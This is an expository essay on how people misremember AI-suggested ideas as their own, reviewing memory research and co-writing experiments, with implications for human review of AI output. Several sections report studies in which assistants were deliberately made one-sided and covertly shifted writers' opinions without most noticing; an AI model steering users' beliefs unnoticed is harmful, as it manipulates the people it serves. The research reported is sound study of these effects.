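# Source confusion in human-AI co-writing and what it means for human oversight

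## The claim, its steps and the terms

Source confusion is a memory error in which a person remembers an idea, a sentence or an event but attributes it to the wrong source. Psychologists know it well from group problem-solving, where people later mix up who thought of what. It can also happen in co-writing, where a person and an AI model each supply ideas or wording and the person decides what stays. The person may later remember some of the model's ideas as their own. This raises questions about credit and about checking, because organisations often rely on a person to review an AI model's output before anyone acts on it, and people may be less critical of an idea they believe was theirs.

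For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to help draft a memo on the risks of moving to a new supplier. She already has two worries of her own, the exchange rate and the supplier's thin cash reserves. The chatbot suggests several more, and she picks one: both of the supplier's warehouses ship through the same port, so a single strike would stop all deliveries. She writes this in her own words and adds a line on how long the company's stock would last. She then leaves the memo for a week while colleagues send figures. When she returns to it, she reads it through, signs it and sends it to the purchasing committee, which takes her signature to mean that a person has checked the contents. But the warehouses use different ports, which she could have found out in ten minutes on the supplier's website.

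Source confusion could carry such an error past her in four steps:

1. AI content enters the text with the writer's assent. The analyst reads the suggestion about the port, decides that it belongs in the memo and writes it in.
2. The writer later takes some of that content for her own. A week on, the analyst remembers the port as something she thought of.
3. She checks what she thinks is hers less strictly. The analyst looks up the chatbot's claims but lets her own stand.
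4. Errors that human oversight exists to catch therefore pass. The committee gets a signed memo with a false statement in it.

The claim holds only if every step does, and any one step can fail while the others hold. An analyst who looks up every factual sentence, whoever thought of it, will find the mistake however bad her memory is. The step about lighter checking means that she checks the sentence less strictly than she would have if she had remembered that the chatbot suggested it. That is plausible for someone who distrusts chatbots, but someone who trusts the chatbot more than herself would check the idea more carefully if she took it for her own. So evidence about memory, however strong, cannot establish the claim without evidence about whether people trust the chatbot more than themselves.

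### Remembering the memo and remembering the source

Suppose a colleague points at the sentence about the port and asks the analyst whether she worked on it. To answer, she needs item memory, the memory of having met or worked on something before. If the colleague then asks where the idea came from, the analyst needs source memory, and in co-writing the possible sources are herself and the AI. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, summarise the two as "old or new?" and "source A or source B?". They explain that people can recognise an item from fairly little information but need more to name its source. The analyst can therefore correctly remember working on the sentence but be wrong about who thought of it.

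The chatbot supplied the idea for the sentence and the analyst supplied the wording, which makes the source harder to remember correctly. For this reason, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ask about idea and wording separately in *The AI Memory Gap*. They call it a mixed workflow when one party has the idea and the other writes it out. The analyst would be correct to say "I wrote that", but she could easily go from there to "I thought of that", which is false.

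People have to infer where a memory came from using what it contains, because memories are not labelled with their source. Psychologists call these judgements source monitoring, after the framework in Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay's *Source Monitoring* (1993). *Monitoring what is real*, a paper on source monitoring errors, gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to the radio.

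Source confusion runs in both directions. The analyst may credit herself with the chatbot's point about the port (misattribution to self), or she may credit the chatbot with her own worry about the exchange rate. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, criticize research on recall for looking almost only at stolen ideas. Experimenters asked people to recall their own contributions to a group and counted the ones that belonged to somebody else. This method cannot detect ideas that people wrongly credit to others. The two errors have very different consequences for oversight. If people really are stricter with a machine's ideas, the analyst who credits the chatbot with her exchange-rate point will check it more than necessary. She loses some time, and perhaps some credit, but this error does not let a false statement through.

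The older name for claiming somebody else's idea without knowing it is cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In a famous case, a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine". *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (Gingerich and Sullivan, 2013) gives a strict definition, in which the person has no recollection of ever having encountered the idea. This definition fits the analyst badly, because she remembers the Monday session, the chatbot and the memo, and has forgotten only who brought up the port.

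Experimenters use the word more loosely, and their standard method helps classify the analyst's mistake. As Perfect and Stark (2012) describe it in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, people take turns proposing solutions to a problem, later try to recall their own, and then try to produce new ones that nobody has mentioned. Somebody else's idea can end up in either list. In the recall list, the person knows the idea came up in the session but is wrong about whose it was, which is the analyst's mistake when she signs. In the list of new ideas, the person doesn't notice that the idea is old. The analyst would make this second error if, three months later, she was writing about another supplier and believed she had just come up with the idea that its warehouses might share a port. Perfect and Stark report that what raises one kind of error can leave the other unchanged, so evidence about ideas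 that people wrongly believe to be new may be of little use in judging a memo waiting for a signature.

### Whose it feels like and whose name is on it

A text can be "hers" through memory, but also through felt ownership, the sense that a text is "mine" regardless of where it came from or who holds the legal rights. Psychologists usually call this psychological ownership. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a paper on AI tools for changing habits, it can come from controlling a thing, knowing it well and putting effort into it. Declared authorship is whom a person publicly names as author. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) treat whether a person feels that she is the author and whose name appears in the header or byline as separate questions.

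The analyst's case shows how all three can differ. On the first Monday she knows that the port came from the chatbot, yet by evening it may feel like her point, since she chose it out of several and worked out what it meant for the company's stock. Her memory is intact and her sense of ownership is high. In another version, the chatbot writes the whole memo and she approves and signs it, though she knows the text is not hers and does not feel that it is. Draxler and colleagues named their effect after this combination, in which people use an AI model much as a politician uses a ghostwriter. A survey respondent quoted by Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* describes how mere approval feels: "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge."

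The analyst could also wrongly believe that she came up with a paragraph of routine compliance language, yet feel no attachment to it. Or she could truthfully write "prepared with AI assistance" at the foot of the memo and still misremember where the sentence about the port came from.

This limits what some evidence can show. Researchers who study authorship in AI-assisted writing have mostly asked people to rate how much a text feels like theirs or how much they contributed, as *Authorship Drift* (2026) points out, and these ratings can differ from what people actually did. A high ownership rating does not mean that the writer has forgotten what the chatbot contributed. Any leniency could also have another explanation, since an analyst who remembers the source perfectly might let a point through only because they grew fond of it while working on it.

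### Two ways to miss the same error

Human oversight means that a person examines AI output and has the ability and authority to correct or reject it. The analyst has the authority, since nobody would stop her deleting the sentence. Her ability is less certain, because if she plans to check the chatbot's text most closely, she has to know which parts it wrote.

The usual explanation for failed oversight is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst with automation bias knows that the chatbot suggested the port and accepts it because she trusts the chatbot, whereas in the four-step claim she accepts it because she thinks it was her own idea and trusts herself. The memo is equally wrong either way, so counting missed errors can't distinguish the two, but they call for different remedies. A reminder to double-check anything the AI wrote might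 work on automation bias, but on the second Monday it would not lead the analyst to check a sentence she sincerely believes is her own.

### Honest confusion, concealment and other people's AI text

Many people knowingly hide their use of AI. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), a study of computing students, describes participants who closed tabs or dimmed their screens to keep others from seeing, and who felt guilty about it but did not become more open. The pattern is similar in offices. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), which looks at knowledge workers like the analyst, cites research in which people's reports of their own use ran up to 40% below their reports of other people's use. The paper attributes the gap to the wish to look good. Memory is a poor explanation because people seldom forget that they use a chatbot at all.

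Concealing AI use is a decision that depends on circumstances. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists some of them, including whether readers could detect the AI's part, the penalty for a false statement, and the stigma of admitting it. Source confusion is much harder to discourage. Hollins and colleagues note that people in memory experiments claim others' ideas even when the experimenters tell them not to or reward them for getting it right. This is good evidence that the error is sincere, although those experiments involved human partners.

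A memo that doesn't mention AI looks the same whether the analyst is ashamed of using a chatbot or has forgotten what it contributed. Zindulka and colleagues warn that the line between accidental and intentional failures to declare AI use may blur. Shame and forgetting can also occur in the same person. An analyst who hides her chatbot use has a reason not to record its suggestions, so when she signs the memo she may have nothing to check her memory against.

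Recognising AI text in strangers' writing is a different skill again, and most people are bad at it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether AI had written someone's self-description and were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review of 30 studies, counts 17 that gave no confidence that people beat chance, with accuracy from 28% to 67%. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites research showing that people who use language models every day for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

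None of these figures measures source confusion. A stranger has only the text to judge by, while the analyst can also draw on her memory of how the memo was written. But the expert reader's skill would not help her, because the sentence about the port is in her own words and has no machine style to notice.

### Which steps have direct tests

Researchers have directly tested whether writers assent to AI text. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, writers could edit an AI version of their own paragraph and then chose which version they preferred. Zindulka and colleagues also directly tested the later mistake about the source by asking people, a week after a session with a chatbot, which ideas and sentences were their own.

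The idea that writers check AI text less carefully when they mistake it for their own is an inference. It is supported by older psychology research, mainly experiments on how critically people judge arguments they believe are theirs. Zindulka and colleagues suggest only as a possibility that users might trust a document too much if they misremember AI content as their own. The closest experiment with AI is probably *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), in which researchers edited scientific abstracts written by either an AI model or people, in some conditions without knowing which was which. That experiment compares AI text with human text, but testing the four-step claim requires comparing text a writer believes is her own with text she believes is the AI's.

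The last step has partial support. The experiment on AI versions of people's paragraphs also gives direct evidence on whether writers approve AI text containing changes they object to, but those writers knew that the paragraph came from an AI model. It is still an inference that a false memory of an idea's source leads a writer to miss an error. To test this, an experimenter would have to plant errors in a chatbot's suggestions, wait a week, have the writers check their own memos, and only then ask where each idea came from, because asking earlier would remind them to look for errors.

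## How AI suggestions enter a writer's thinking

To learn how AI content gets into a text, researchers have mainly studied inline suggestions, the grey continuations that an email program or word processor shows at the cursor when the writer stops typing. A text editor with inline suggestions can log every keystroke, so researchers can compare what appeared on the screen with what the writer did next. The analyst, by contrast, asked a chatbot for risks, and it answered in a separate window.

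*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later experiments adapted. Participants wrote a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor sent their text to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. About 1.5 seconds after the pause, a continuation began to appear letter by letter, as though a co-author were typing it. The writer could press tab to accept it a word at a time, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

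People often stop typing to think, and keystroke researchers rely on this. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's history, classifies a long pause before a burst of text as planning. A suggestion that appears during a pause therefore tends to arrive while the writer is still deciding what to say.

### Composing from memory and composing by reaction

In the classic account by the writing researchers Flower and Hayes, a writer starts from the topic and the audience, searches her memory for something to say, puts it into words and evaluates the result. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) found that inline suggestions change this order. In what the paper calls reactive writing, the writer first evaluates an idea the AI supplied, then draws on her own memory to respond to it.

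Researchers interviewed 19 people right after a writing session, while showing them a replay of it. The interviewer paused the replay at each important moment, such as when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. Most of what the writers described fits a sequence of three stages.

The first way AI suggestions enter a writer's thinking is by capturing attention. People began with their own material, such as friends they had made during the pandemic or a wife who had lost friends over political arguments online, but when a suggestion appeared, they read it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Another, a trained writer, typed as fast as possible to keep the suggestions from appearing.

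Next the writer decides whether to keep the suggestion, usually based on whether she agrees with it. Bhat and colleagues call this agreement-governed inclusion. Some people accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to say. Good prose also made suggestions easier to accept. One participant thought the sentences sounded like somebody who had researched the topic, and after about four of them began pressing tab without reading to the end.

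In the last stage, post-hoc personalization, the writer makes the accepted text her own. She might replace "however" with "but", shorten a sentence or add an example from her life. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people all over the world, then felt he had to explain why he had said it, so he supported the model's claim with his own experience. Older memory experiments link this kind of elaboration to later mistakes about who had an idea.

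Rejecting a suggestion did not always end its influence. Two participants who disliked the model's suggestions wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still determined what they wrote about.

The analyst's mistake about the port fits the second stage. A shared port is a risk for any supplier that has one, so when she asked herself whether she agreed, she did. But agreeing with the reasoning gave her no information about where this supplier's warehouses ship from.

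The interviews are good evidence of how people write with suggestions but poor evidence of what they remember. One participant correctly identified the assistant as the source, saying that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without it. But that participant had just watched a replay showing which suggestions appeared and which were accepted, and the analyst has no replay to consult.

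### What the session logs add

Nineteen people are too few to show how common a process is, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. They took these from the 1,506 sessions Jakesch and colleagues had published, leaving out incomplete records and outliers. Because the two papers analyse largely the same people, their agreement does not count as a replication.

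The logs support the idea that suggestions take up attention. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of those seconds. Based on the pauses of people writing alone, Bhat and colleagues calculated that suggestions would have been on screen for only 72 seconds. They attribute the other 40 seconds or so to reading and judging the suggestions.

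To see whether the assistant's ideas also entered the essays, the researchers sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or global connectivity. When the assistant was critical of social media, for example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of its suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Across all topics, how often the assistant suggested a topic accounted for 85% of the variation in how much space that topic took up in the essays.

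Bhat and colleagues also found that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the writer's essay by 3.97. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would appear in about 50%. When they counted only words that people had typed themselves, seeing a suggestion still multiplied the odds by 1.65, which would raise the same topic from 20% to about 29%.

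The second figure excludes accepted words but includes what the people who accepted them went on to write. If someone accepts a sentence about loneliness and then types two more about a lonely friend, the two typed sentences count. The figure therefore shows that people develop the assistant's topics in their own words, which matters a great deal for the analyst, but it doesn't show what happens to a writer who accepts nothing.

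Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The model continued whatever the writer had already typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about it. Popular topics would appear in both suggestions and essays even if neither affected the other. Random assignment solves part of this problem. People randomly assigned the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying than people writing alone, so the assistants did steer the choice of topics, though the exact odds are less trustworthy.

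### Why writers felt in control

The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed rarely felt steered by the suggestions. They were confident that they were in charge because they could reject a suggestion or change it later. One could see in the replay that the post had drifted from a neutral position but was comfortable with that, saying, "I have my free will, I hope." Another denied being influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. A third had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up covering fake news, mental health and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

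They were right about the text, since they could delete anything. But they could only choose among the ideas that appeared, and they had no say in which ones did. The analyst was in the same position when she picked the port from a list of risks. She made a real choice, but it gave her no reason to wonder what was missing from the list.

In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), a study of writing with an AI agent, some participants expected live suggestions to affect their arguments even if they tried to avoid it. Writers seem to find this influence harder to notice in their own finished text than to anticipate.

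### When the writer's opinion moves too

Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI that changes what people write about also changes what they believe. They gave the model hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad, while a control group wrote without help. With only one instruction at the start, the model began to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second one just before the writer's latest sentence.

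Five hundred judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* reports that people with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. The average post moved by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Convenience explains some of this shift, since people who finished quickly moved furthest. But those who spent four to six minutes, plenty of time for a five-sentence post, still moved by d = 0.34.

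After writing, participants answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. In the control group 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The shift in opinion was d = 0.22 with that assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. People evidently wrote some things without coming to believe them. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people might have felt bound by their answers, so they could compare groups but not measure how any one person's opinion changed.

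Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total for *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*). *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, some of them with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that always favoured it. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 to 5 where one point separates "not sure" from the next answer.

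The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words. They chose to accept nothing, so they may differ from the others in ways that random assignment did not balance. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing should have tended to disagree with the assistant initially, which makes it more striking that they ended up closer to its position.

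A third group read the AI's arguments as a static list before they started writing. Dolan reports that the autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that new information isn't the whole explanation. Something about seeing the arguments while writing seems to matter, although this comparison cannot separate the effects of timing, repetition, and writing in response.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. People with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, and the control group did not. Some participants were warned about the bias before they wrote, and others learned of it straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers,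 told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). These warnings were about the assistant's slant on a public question, which is different from warning a writer that a draft may misstate her own view.

Nobody yet knows why writers' opinions shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their views to fit what they have written, infer their views from it, or have the assistant's arguments more readily in mind. The last explanation fits especially well for people who accepted none of the suggestions. Gradual persuasion fits the earlier data poorly, because Jakesch and colleagues found that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence.

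About three quarters of the people with biased assistance called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and Dolan reports that most denied any influence on their thinking. In the earlier experiment, only 10% of the people who seemed to share the model's opinion noticed its slant, compared with 30% of those who seemed to disagree, which suggests that people are less likely to notice bias they agree with.

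Many of the participants who said the assistant had not changed their minds may have been right. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who approved of social media by ten percentage points, so most participants would probably have given the same answer without the assistant. The experiments show that opinions shifted across groups and that few people reported being influenced, but they cannot identify which individuals were wrong about whether they had been influenced.

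### Assistants without an assigned opinion

Researchers deliberately made the assistants in all these experiments one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how much influence was possible, and Bhat and colleagues say their strongest conclusions apply only to opinionated systems. The models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also several generations old. A newer model might produce more persuasive text or present more sides of a question, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how much an ordinary assistant influences writers today.

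But ordinary assistants do affect what people write. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story, once with an AI suggestion beside the editor and once without. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and were not trying to promote a view. Because any two texts about the same story will overlap, they compared every response with the suggestion for that task, including responses by people who had not seen it. Responses by people who had seen the suggestion were closer to it in wording, sentence structure and positive or negative tone. They were also closer in meaning, but not by enough to rule out chance. The effects were small and came mostly from the task in which the AI gave a complete answer instead of an outline.

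When Welzel and Vincent asked whether people would have done the task differently without the suggestion, 28 of the 47 said yes, and 15 said that their ideas would have been different. People acknowledged the AI's influence much more often than in the opinion experiments, but the questions differed, and it is easier to admit that a suggestion was useful than that it changed one's mind.

AI suggestions can also introduce bias that nobody chose. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants in which inline suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

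The analyst's case is closer to the experiment in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), because its participants asked an AI model for ideas instead of receiving them unprompted. Sixty people listed arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to come up with at least three ideas alone first. Those who started with GPT-4 had ideas that overlapped considerably more with its suggestions (d = 0.75). Part of this difference is unavoidable, because people can't borrow from suggestions they haven't seen yet, but that is also why thinking alone first is useful. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, so that he knows the original idea was his. The analyst was already worried about the exchange rate and the cash reserves before she opened the chatbot, but she hadn't written those worries down.

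How a person uses an AI writing tool may matter more than which tool they use. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) compared autocomplete with a Socratic assistant. Students' ideas ranged more widely with the Socratic assistant, but how actively students thought for themselves was associated with a much larger difference.

### The standard a reviewer applies

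A reviewer can check a text against facts or against her own judgement. An analyst who has written a memo with an AI can look up on the supplier's website which port its warehouses use, and the answer won't depend on what she has come to believe. But no website can confirm the memo's claim that the port is the most serious risk. She has to judge that herself, and her judgement may have moved towards the AI's view while she was writing.

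On the same five-point scale, a text that argues for a 5 is two points too strong for a reviewer whose own view is 3. If writing with the assistant has moved her to 3.5, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points and she is less likely to object. Her agreement is still sincere, but it is weaker evidence that the text is sound, because the assistant influenced both the text and the view she compares it with. This is an inference from the opinion experiments, which measured what people believed, not how well they reviewed.

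Wang (2026) argues in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* that a writer's standard can also slip without any change of opinion. Trying to get a passage right can show her connections in her material that change what she demands of the argument. If an AI model supplies a passage that works, she can accept it for good reasons, understand it completely and stop before she makes those connections. The analyst might have been about to notice that her two worries were related, because a supplier with little cash could go bankrupt if the exchange rate turned against it. She would then have asked how the supplier protects itself against currency swings. With the port included, the memo looked finished, so she never asked, and when she reviews it she won't notice that the answer is missing. Wang's argument is philosophical and includes no data on how often this happens.

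None of this is a source-memory error. The analyst could remember that the port came from the chatbot and still overrate it, because her opinion of the risk has changed. Neither Jakesch and colleagues nor, in the published accounts, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people could say which ideas came from the assistant. The two problems also need different remedies, because marking every AI sentence in the memo would correct her memory of the source but would not change her opinion of the risk.

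It is not clear how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and the analyst signs the memo after a week. Research on other tasks suggests that an AI model's influence can continue after people stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had classified medical images with a biased system repeated its errors when they later worked alone. In the analyst's case, rereading the memo might renew the influence, since on the second Monday she sees the argument about the port again, now in her own words.

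## How memory decides where an idea came from

A week after her session with the chatbot, the analyst may remember how the suggestion about the port looked in the chat window, what else she was doing that morning, her alarm at the thought of a strike, and the effort of working out how long the company's stock would last. The source monitoring framework of Johnson and colleagues describes how people use such details to judge who had an idea.

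The traces that matter most are perceptual detail (what the person saw or heard), context (when and where), emotion, and cognitive operations (the mental work the person did at the time). They are useful because they tend to differ by source. Ideas from other people usually come with more sights and sounds, while ideas a person thought up usually come with more mental work. If the analyst can still picture the port in the chat window, she will credit the chatbot, but if she remembers only thinking hard about it, she will probably credit herself.

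People mostly make this judgement quickly and without noticing, from the general character of the memory. They can also reason it out, as the analyst might if she reflected that she had read nothing about the supplier's warehouses before that Monday, so the idea could hardly have been hers. This checking takes attention, and Hollins and colleagues point out that people may not do enough of it when remembering already takes a lot of effort.

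If this is right, people with less attention to spare should make more errors, but the evidence from ageing is mixed. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* (Sinha, Singh and Kumar, 2009) summarises 2007 experiments in which McCabe and colleagues found that older adults claimed more of other people's answers as their own than young adults did. McCabe and colleagues attributed this to a failure to check systematically. In 2011, Perfect and three co-workers found no such increase with age when people recalled freely.

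When people have only weak specific memories of where an idea came from, they judge its source by how familiar it seems or how easily it comes to mind. Both are poor guides, since rereading a sentence makes it more familiar no matter who wrote it. The framework of Johnson and colleagues covers everyday errors such as telling a joke to the person you heard it from, which happens when the joke is familiar but you have forgotten the occasion on which you heard it.

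Sources that resemble each other are also harder to tell apart. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that similarity between sources, distraction and the setting in which people remember all affect how often they mistake somebody else's answer for their own. *Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016) reports that people claimed more ideas from a partner of their own sex, and more when they recalled alone than when the partner was in the room. A chatbot has no face, and often no voice, to remember it by. Its suggestions appear in the memo in the same typeface as everything else, and the analyst rereads them alone. These conditions should make the chatbot easy to forget as a source, though this is an inference from experiments with human partners.

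### Counting the errors

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy introduced the standard experiment in 1989. Students in groups of four named examples of a category, such as kinds of bird. Later they listed the examples they had given themselves, and then new ones. The experimenters had a record of who had said what, so they could trace every answer to its source.

In a summary quoted by The Marginalian (2014), the psychologist Ronald Kellogg reports that 75% of the participants claimed at least one example that belonged to somebody else. Preston and Wegner, in *The Eureka Error* (2007), put the rate of plagiarism in such experiments at 3–9%. The figures are compatible because Kellogg's is a share of people, while Preston and Wegner's is a share of answers. If each answer has a 7% chance of being somebody else's, a person who gives 16 answers has about a 69% chance of claiming at least one. Documents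 that contain many ideas can therefore often include this error, even if it is rare for any single idea.

Some of these errors may not have been failures of memory. Brown and Murphy required people to give as many answers as they had originally contributed, so someone who had named four birds but remembered only three still had to write down a fourth. Hollins and colleagues note that people in this position may guess, or give an answer they know is not theirs. In their own experiments, they let people stop when they ran out of answers, and people still claimed some of their partners' answers as their own.

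People can also mistake a computer's contributions for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (Marsh and Bower, 1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in four letter puzzles. They then tried to recall the words they had found and to find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. They made more errors after a longer delay, and the error rate also depended on how thoroughly they had first processed the words.

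This is direct evidence, from three decades before chatbots, that people mistake a machine's contributions for their own. It doesn't show that they do so more readily than with a human partner, because the task also differed. Everyone was searching the same letters, so a participant might easily have been about to find the word the computer found. The analyst was much less likely to have thought of the port without help.

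### Is a claimed idea just a strong memory?

Marsh and Bower explained their results with a single quantity, the strength of a memory. On average, the words people found on their own leave the strongest memories, their partner's words leave weaker ones, and new words have the weakest. People judge that a word came up in the session if its memory is stronger than one cut-off, and that they found it themselves if the memory also passes a second, higher cut-off. When the memory of a partner's word is unusually strong, it passes both cut-offs and the person claims the word as their own.

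Marsh and Landau found some support for this in 1995. They measured how quickly people recognised a string of letters as a real word, which people do faster when the word is fresh in memory. Participants were faster to recognise the partner's words that they later claimed as their own than the ones they did not claim.

The strength account is simple because it doesn't assume that people remember the source. Experiments can test its prediction that anything that strengthens people's memory of a partner's idea should make them more likely to claim it as their own.

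In 1997, Marsh, Landau and Hicks proposed instead that people often fail to consider where an idea came from. Their participants worked on realistic problems in groups and later tried to think of new solutions. They repeated fewer old ideas when the experimenters got them to pay attention to the source of each idea while generating solutions. So at least some participants had the information they needed and were not using it. But these errors occurred when people listed new ideas, and paying attention to the source helps less with the analyst's kind of mistake, which occurs when people list ideas they recall.

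### Improving an idea and imagining it

People who plagiarise in real life have usually thought about an idea and developed it after hearing it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, therefore added a step to Brown and Murphy's design. After producing ideas in a group, participants pictured and rated a quarter of the ideas, thought of improvements to another quarter, heard a third quarter again, and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to recall which ideas had been their own.

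Improving other people's ideas led people to claim more of them as their own, but imagining those ideas did not. Memory strength doesn't explain the difference, because imagining and improving strengthened memory by the same amount, judging by how many of their own ideas people correctly recalled. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which Stark and colleagues offered money for avoiding plagiarism.

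Perfect and Stark report that improving an idea once can triple errors, and that improving it twice has produced up to 13 times as many. Repeatedly imagining an idea had no such effect. A longer delay before the test increased the effect of improving an idea but did not change the effect of imagining it.

Asking people directly about the source did not prevent these errors either. In a 2007 experiment that Sinha and colleagues summarise, participants judged the source of each idea instead of listing ideas from memory. They could not overlook the question, yet they still claimed other people's ideas as their own after improving them. The neglect that Marsh, Landau and Hicks identified therefore can't fully explain these errors. If someone asked the analyst who had thought of the port, she might consider the question carefully and still answer wrongly.

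Improving an idea changes several things at once, and the Plymouth psychologists who ran these studies spent years separating them. One change is added detail, and people might claim ideas as their own because they remember them in detail. Stark and Perfect (2006), in *Elaboration inflation*, tested this by having participants imagine ideas that somebody else had already improved. The participants had just as much detail to remember, but they claimed these ideas no more often than ideas they had done nothing with.

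People are more likely to claim an idea as their own after improving it, and wanting to think that good ideas were theirs doesn't seem to explain why. In a 2008 experiment, Perfect and Stark asked participants to make zero, one or three improvements to each of the group's ideas. They also gave each idea an arbitrary rating, which they said came from a panel of judges. The more improvements participants had made to an idea, the more likely they were to claim it, whatever its rating. Only the ratings affected how often participants presented an old idea as a new one.

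An expert partner had much the same effect as a high rating. Perfect, Field and Jones (2009), in *Source Credibility and Idea Improvement Have Independent Effects on Unconscious Plagiarism Errors*, gave each participant a partner who posed as an expert in one of two topics. The partner worked for the experimenters and offered the same ideas in either role. A day later, participants were no more likely to remember an expert's ideas as their own, though the partner's expertise did affect which old ideas they offered as new. So the analyst's opinion of the chatbot may have little effect on whether she remembers its ideas as hers.

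### The test of personal relevance

That left the possibility that people adapt an idea to their own lives when they improve it. Someone asked to improve the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might imagine painting the brick to match her own hallway. A week later she remembers a doorstop in her hallway and concludes that the idea must have been hers.

Perfect and Stark tested this in 2012 by varying whom the improvements were for. Students in groups of four thought of unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then wrote three ways to make some of the ideas more useful in their own lives, and three ways to make others more useful to someone over 65. They only imagined a third set of the ideas, and did nothing with the rest. A second experiment used the same procedure with students' ideas for improving their course, the university's facilities, the city centre and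 student life. A week later, 27 students in the first experiment and 29 in the second tried to recall their own ideas. The table shows the share of the ideas they listed that had come from someone else.

| What the students had done with the ideas | Uses for objects | Student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for themselves | 36.6% | 41.5% |
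| Improved them for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

It made almost no difference whom the students had improved the ideas for, so personal relevance can't explain the effect, at least for small ideas like these. Each experiment had fewer than 30 people, so a slight influence could have gone unnoticed, but a large one should have appeared in at least one experiment.

The 37% is the share of a student's list made up of other people's ideas that the student had improved, not the share of improved ideas that the student claimed. In a full group, each student improved 12 ideas from other people for his or her own use, and in the first experiment the average student later claimed 1.37 of them, or about 11%. The average student also claimed 0.26, or about 2%, of the 12 ideas from others that he or she had done nothing with. The share of the list is much higher because each student had only four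 ideas of his or her own in each set, so one or two borrowed ones made up a large part of it. For a memo that somebody has to check, the 11% is the more useful kind of figure because it measures what share of another party's ideas a person claims.

### Why mental work is misleading

Perfect and Stark think that people judge where an idea came from by a usually reliable clue, the traces that mental work leaves in memory. Thinking of an idea takes such work, so an idea remembered with these traces is probably one's own. But improving someone else's idea takes the same kind of work, so the improver's memory contains both the sound of the other person proposing the idea and traces of the improver's own thinking. If the sound fades, or the improver gives it too little weight, the memory seems like one of having had the idea. Imagining an idea leaves a picture instead, which people don't mistake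 for the work of invention.

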